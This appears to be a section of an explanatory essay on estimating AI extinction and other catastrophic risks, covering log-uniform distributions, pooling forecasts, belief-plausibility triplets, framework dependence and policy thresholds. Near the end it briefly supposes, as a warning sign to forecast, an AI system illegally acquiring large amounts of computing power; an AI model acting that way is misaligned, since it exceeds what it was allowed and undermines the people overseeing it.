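After seeing estimates this far apart, an analyst might believe only that a risk lies somewhere between one in a million and 1. If each order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the distribution is log-uniform. For a range from a to b, the median is √(ab) and the mean is

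(b − a)/ln(b/a)

The table shows how the two respond when the range changes:

| Range of the risk | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1 | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| One in a trillion to 1 | 0.0001% | 3.6% |
| One in a million to 10% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The mean depends mostly on the top of the range. In the first row, the risk has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding 10%, and that sixth of the distribution accounts for 90% of the mean. Extending the range down to one in a trillion reduces the median a thousandfold but only halves the mean.

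For a bet on whether the catastrophe happens, the right figure is the mean, because the chance of the event is the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. The mean also maximises a forecaster's expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a reason to expect inflated forecasts, because the median may be closer to what people consider their true belief. But someone who bets at the median, 0.1%, offers odds of almost 1,000 to 1 against an event that has a 7% chance under their own distribution.

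Critics of this method object that it ranks the least understood risks highest. Scientists have studied asteroids closely enough to put the risk of a civilisation-ending impact this century very low, but a hazard that nobody understands gets 7% because nobody can rule out the top of the range. If a device could remove this hazard but had a 1% chance of killing everyone, people who go by the mean should switch it on, even though they have no positive evidence that the hazard exists.

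The mistake is in the distribution, and using the median instead only hides it. A 1 in 6 chance that a risk exceeds 10% is a strong claim that needs a reason, even though it looks like an expression of ignorance. It also can't be right for every unfamiliar hazard. If twenty independent hazards each had a 7.2% chance of ending humanity this century, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did. Most such proposals therefore need a much lower upper limit, or very little weight near the top. An analyst who wouldn't use the device should lower the top of the distribution and explain why.

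The spread still matters even once the mean is known. Someone with the log-uniform distribution thinks there is an 81% chance that the risk is below the 7.2% mean, so research would probably lower their estimate, as Garfinkel argued about speculative risks. They should accept the same bets today as someone who is sure that the risk is exactly 7.2%, but they should spend much more on research, because the other person expects to learn nothing from it.

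### Combining people rather than possibilities

Averaging one person's uncertainty differs from pooling several people's forecasts. Many forecasters prefer a geometric mean for pooling, and they should apply it to odds rather than probabilities. If a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to toss, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time, the chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, which don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50%.

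The choice of average makes little difference to the tournament's figures for AI extinction but a great deal to the follow-up study's:

| Estimates combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |

Lohn recommends the geometric method, which statisticians call logarithmic pooling, for people who have assessed the same evidence. Its main advantage is that new evidence leads to the same result whether the experts' estimates are updated before or after pooling. For example, if two experts give probabilities of 1% and 50%, the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 9%. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises this to 50%, which is also the result of updating each expert's estimate first and then pooling. With arithmetic averaging, pooling first gives 77% and updating first gives 50%.

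The 77% can be correct, though. If exactly one of the experts has the right model, the evidence also helps identify which one. It was about five times as probable under the model of the expert at 50% as under the other's, so that expert now deserves more weight. With the experts reweighted, the result is 77% whether you average their estimates before or after updating.

An analyst who thinks that one of several accounts is correct should therefore use a weighted arithmetic mean. Logarithmic pooling suits people who start from much the same information and make errors in both directions, but one extremely low estimate can dominate the result. Adding a third estimate of one in a trillion to the estimates of 0.38% and 3% cuts the logarithmically pooled figure from 1.1% to 1 in 200,000, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 1.7% to 1.1%.

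### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks experts often disagree because a single probability mixes up different questions. He gives the example of estimating how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star on the next roll, when someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

- The *belief* in a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one.
- The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't.
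- The *probability* is 1/3, if the unseen sides resemble the seen ones.

The distance between belief and plausibility represents ignorance. Once someone has seen all six sides, the three numbers are the same.

Lohn proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. A probability of 25% could come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0, meaning the expert knows everything relevant and the outcome is still random. It could also come from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, meaning the expert knows almost nothing and has slightly more evidence against the catastrophe than for it.

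The 250-fold gap in the follow-up study could even conceal identical beliefs:

| Group | For catastrophe | Against catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

These triplets are hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for them. If they were accurate, the groups would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe but not on the evidence against it. Further debate about how AI might kill people would then not help resolve their disagreement.

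Turning ignorance back into a probability is difficult with this method. The 1/3 for the die depends on an assumption about the unseen sides, and other assumptions are just as natural. If each unseen side has an even chance of a star, the overall probability is 42%. Laplace's rule, applied to the three seen sides, gives each unseen side a 40% chance, which makes the overall probability 37%. The concerned group's 25% is much shakier, because it is based on the 0.2% of the relevant considerations that the group claims to understand.

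When experts' estimates are combined, the result depends on whether their remaining confidence reflects ignorance or belief that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. He acknowledges that these rules can produce strange results and that people have less practice with belief than with probability.

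His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the rules, is that officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers would help them distinguish a well-supported 1% from a guess of 1%.

### Whether the number depends on the framework

A writer on LessWrong made the more radical argument in early 2026 that unprecedented catastrophes have no probability that is stable across reasonable frameworks. A framework means the concepts and causal assumptions someone brings to a problem. Asteroid impacts do have a stable probability, because everyone accepts the same physics and each new observation of the sky bears directly on the risk.

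With AI, the argument goes, people disagree about what would cause a catastrophe. Another year without one is about as likely under a framework in which disaster comes later as under one in which it never comes, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and people's estimates barely change. Some evidence could even widen the disagreement. If an AI system finds many unknown flaws in widely used software, people using one framework might see a warning, while people using another might see a benefit to security. Unlimited computing power wouldn't settle the dispute, because even an ideal reasoner would have to favour simple hypotheses, and which hypotheses are simple depends on the language used to describe them.

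The critics in the comments answered by imagining a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a moon-sized one approaching and can work out the danger from general physics. Similarly, people who disagree about AI catastrophe argue about algorithms, economics and politics, and everyday evidence bears on all of these. The essay's writer replied that the planet's inhabitants agree about the mechanism, while the two sides of the AI debate do not.

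In the tournament, experts and superforecasters made different predictions about AI benchmarks, and the experts were more accurate, so ordinary evidence can test some of the assumptions behind the risk estimates. But forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about extinction, which suggests that the evidence hasn't yet tested the assumptions that most affect those estimates.

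Disagreement about the prior also matters less when the evidence is strong. Suppose two people start with probabilities of 50% and 1% for a catastrophe. Evidence that favours catastrophe by a factor of 1.2 moves them to 55% and 1.2%, so they still disagree widely. Evidence that favours safety by a factor of 1,000 moves them to 0.1% and 0.001%. Their odds are still 99 times apart, but they would now make the same choice in many decisions.

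The LessWrong essay's best suggestion is to look for warning signs whose meaning both sides accept in advance. For example, one side might put the chance that an AI system illegally acquires a large amount of computing power by 2030 at 50%, and the other at 5%. If it happens, the odds favoring the first side's model over the second's rise tenfold. If it doesn't, they fall by nearly half. Both sides have to write down their predictions first, since almost any event can seem to fit a framework afterwards.

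The essay also argues that nobody could ever confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because a recovery might always come later. That is a good reason to choose a more precise event whose outcome doesn't depend on what happens later, such as "no humans are alive on 1 January 2100".

### Estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a state needs a justification reasonable people can accept before it restricts what people do, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't provide one. They would reject restrictions on AI development and favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

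A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor also say, that they would increase the danger. The reader added that a policy suited to a range of estimates should also work well if the risk is high.

People who decline to name a probability still have to make decisions that depend on one. Suppose a ticket pays £6 if Lohn's die shows a star. It is clearly worth buying for less than £1 and clearly not worth more than £4. At £2, belief and plausibility don't settle whether to buy it, but the customer must still decide. Anyone who buys it to make money is acting as if a star has at least a 1 in 3 chance.

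The same applies to a law that costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000. It is worth passing when the risk is above 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that threshold, so a government that trusts either group doesn't need to choose between them, but the sceptics' 0.1% is below it. If the law costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 2%, and the government has to decide how much weight to give each group.

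A range is enough when every credible figure in it leads to the same decision. Otherwise, someone has to weigh the possibilities, and it is better to do so openly. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about legitimacy may still justify demanding stronger evidence before a government imposes large burdens on people who reject the estimate. A government can apply this principle about state power without treating the risk as zero.

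### What a good report contains

Beard and colleagues judge methods by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use them, and how useful the results are to decision-makers. They also found that researchers often keep citing poor estimates after better ones have appeared. A report that meets these concerns would include:

- the event, defined precisely enough to check, with a date by which it would have to happen
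- the reference classes considered, the rate in each, and the reasons for the weights
- the shape of the tail, and how much the answer changes under another plausible shape
- the chance that the main argument is wrong, the probability of the event in that case, and the size of the unlisted remainder
- who supplied any expert estimates, how the analyst chose them, how many dropped out, and the exact wording and format of the questions
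- the mean, the median and the full range, with the method of averaging
- the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe and against it, stated separately
- the observations that would change the estimate, with the size of each change written down in advance
- the probability at which the decision would change, and which of the estimates fall on either side of it
- the date of the estimate, and any earlier estimate that it replaces
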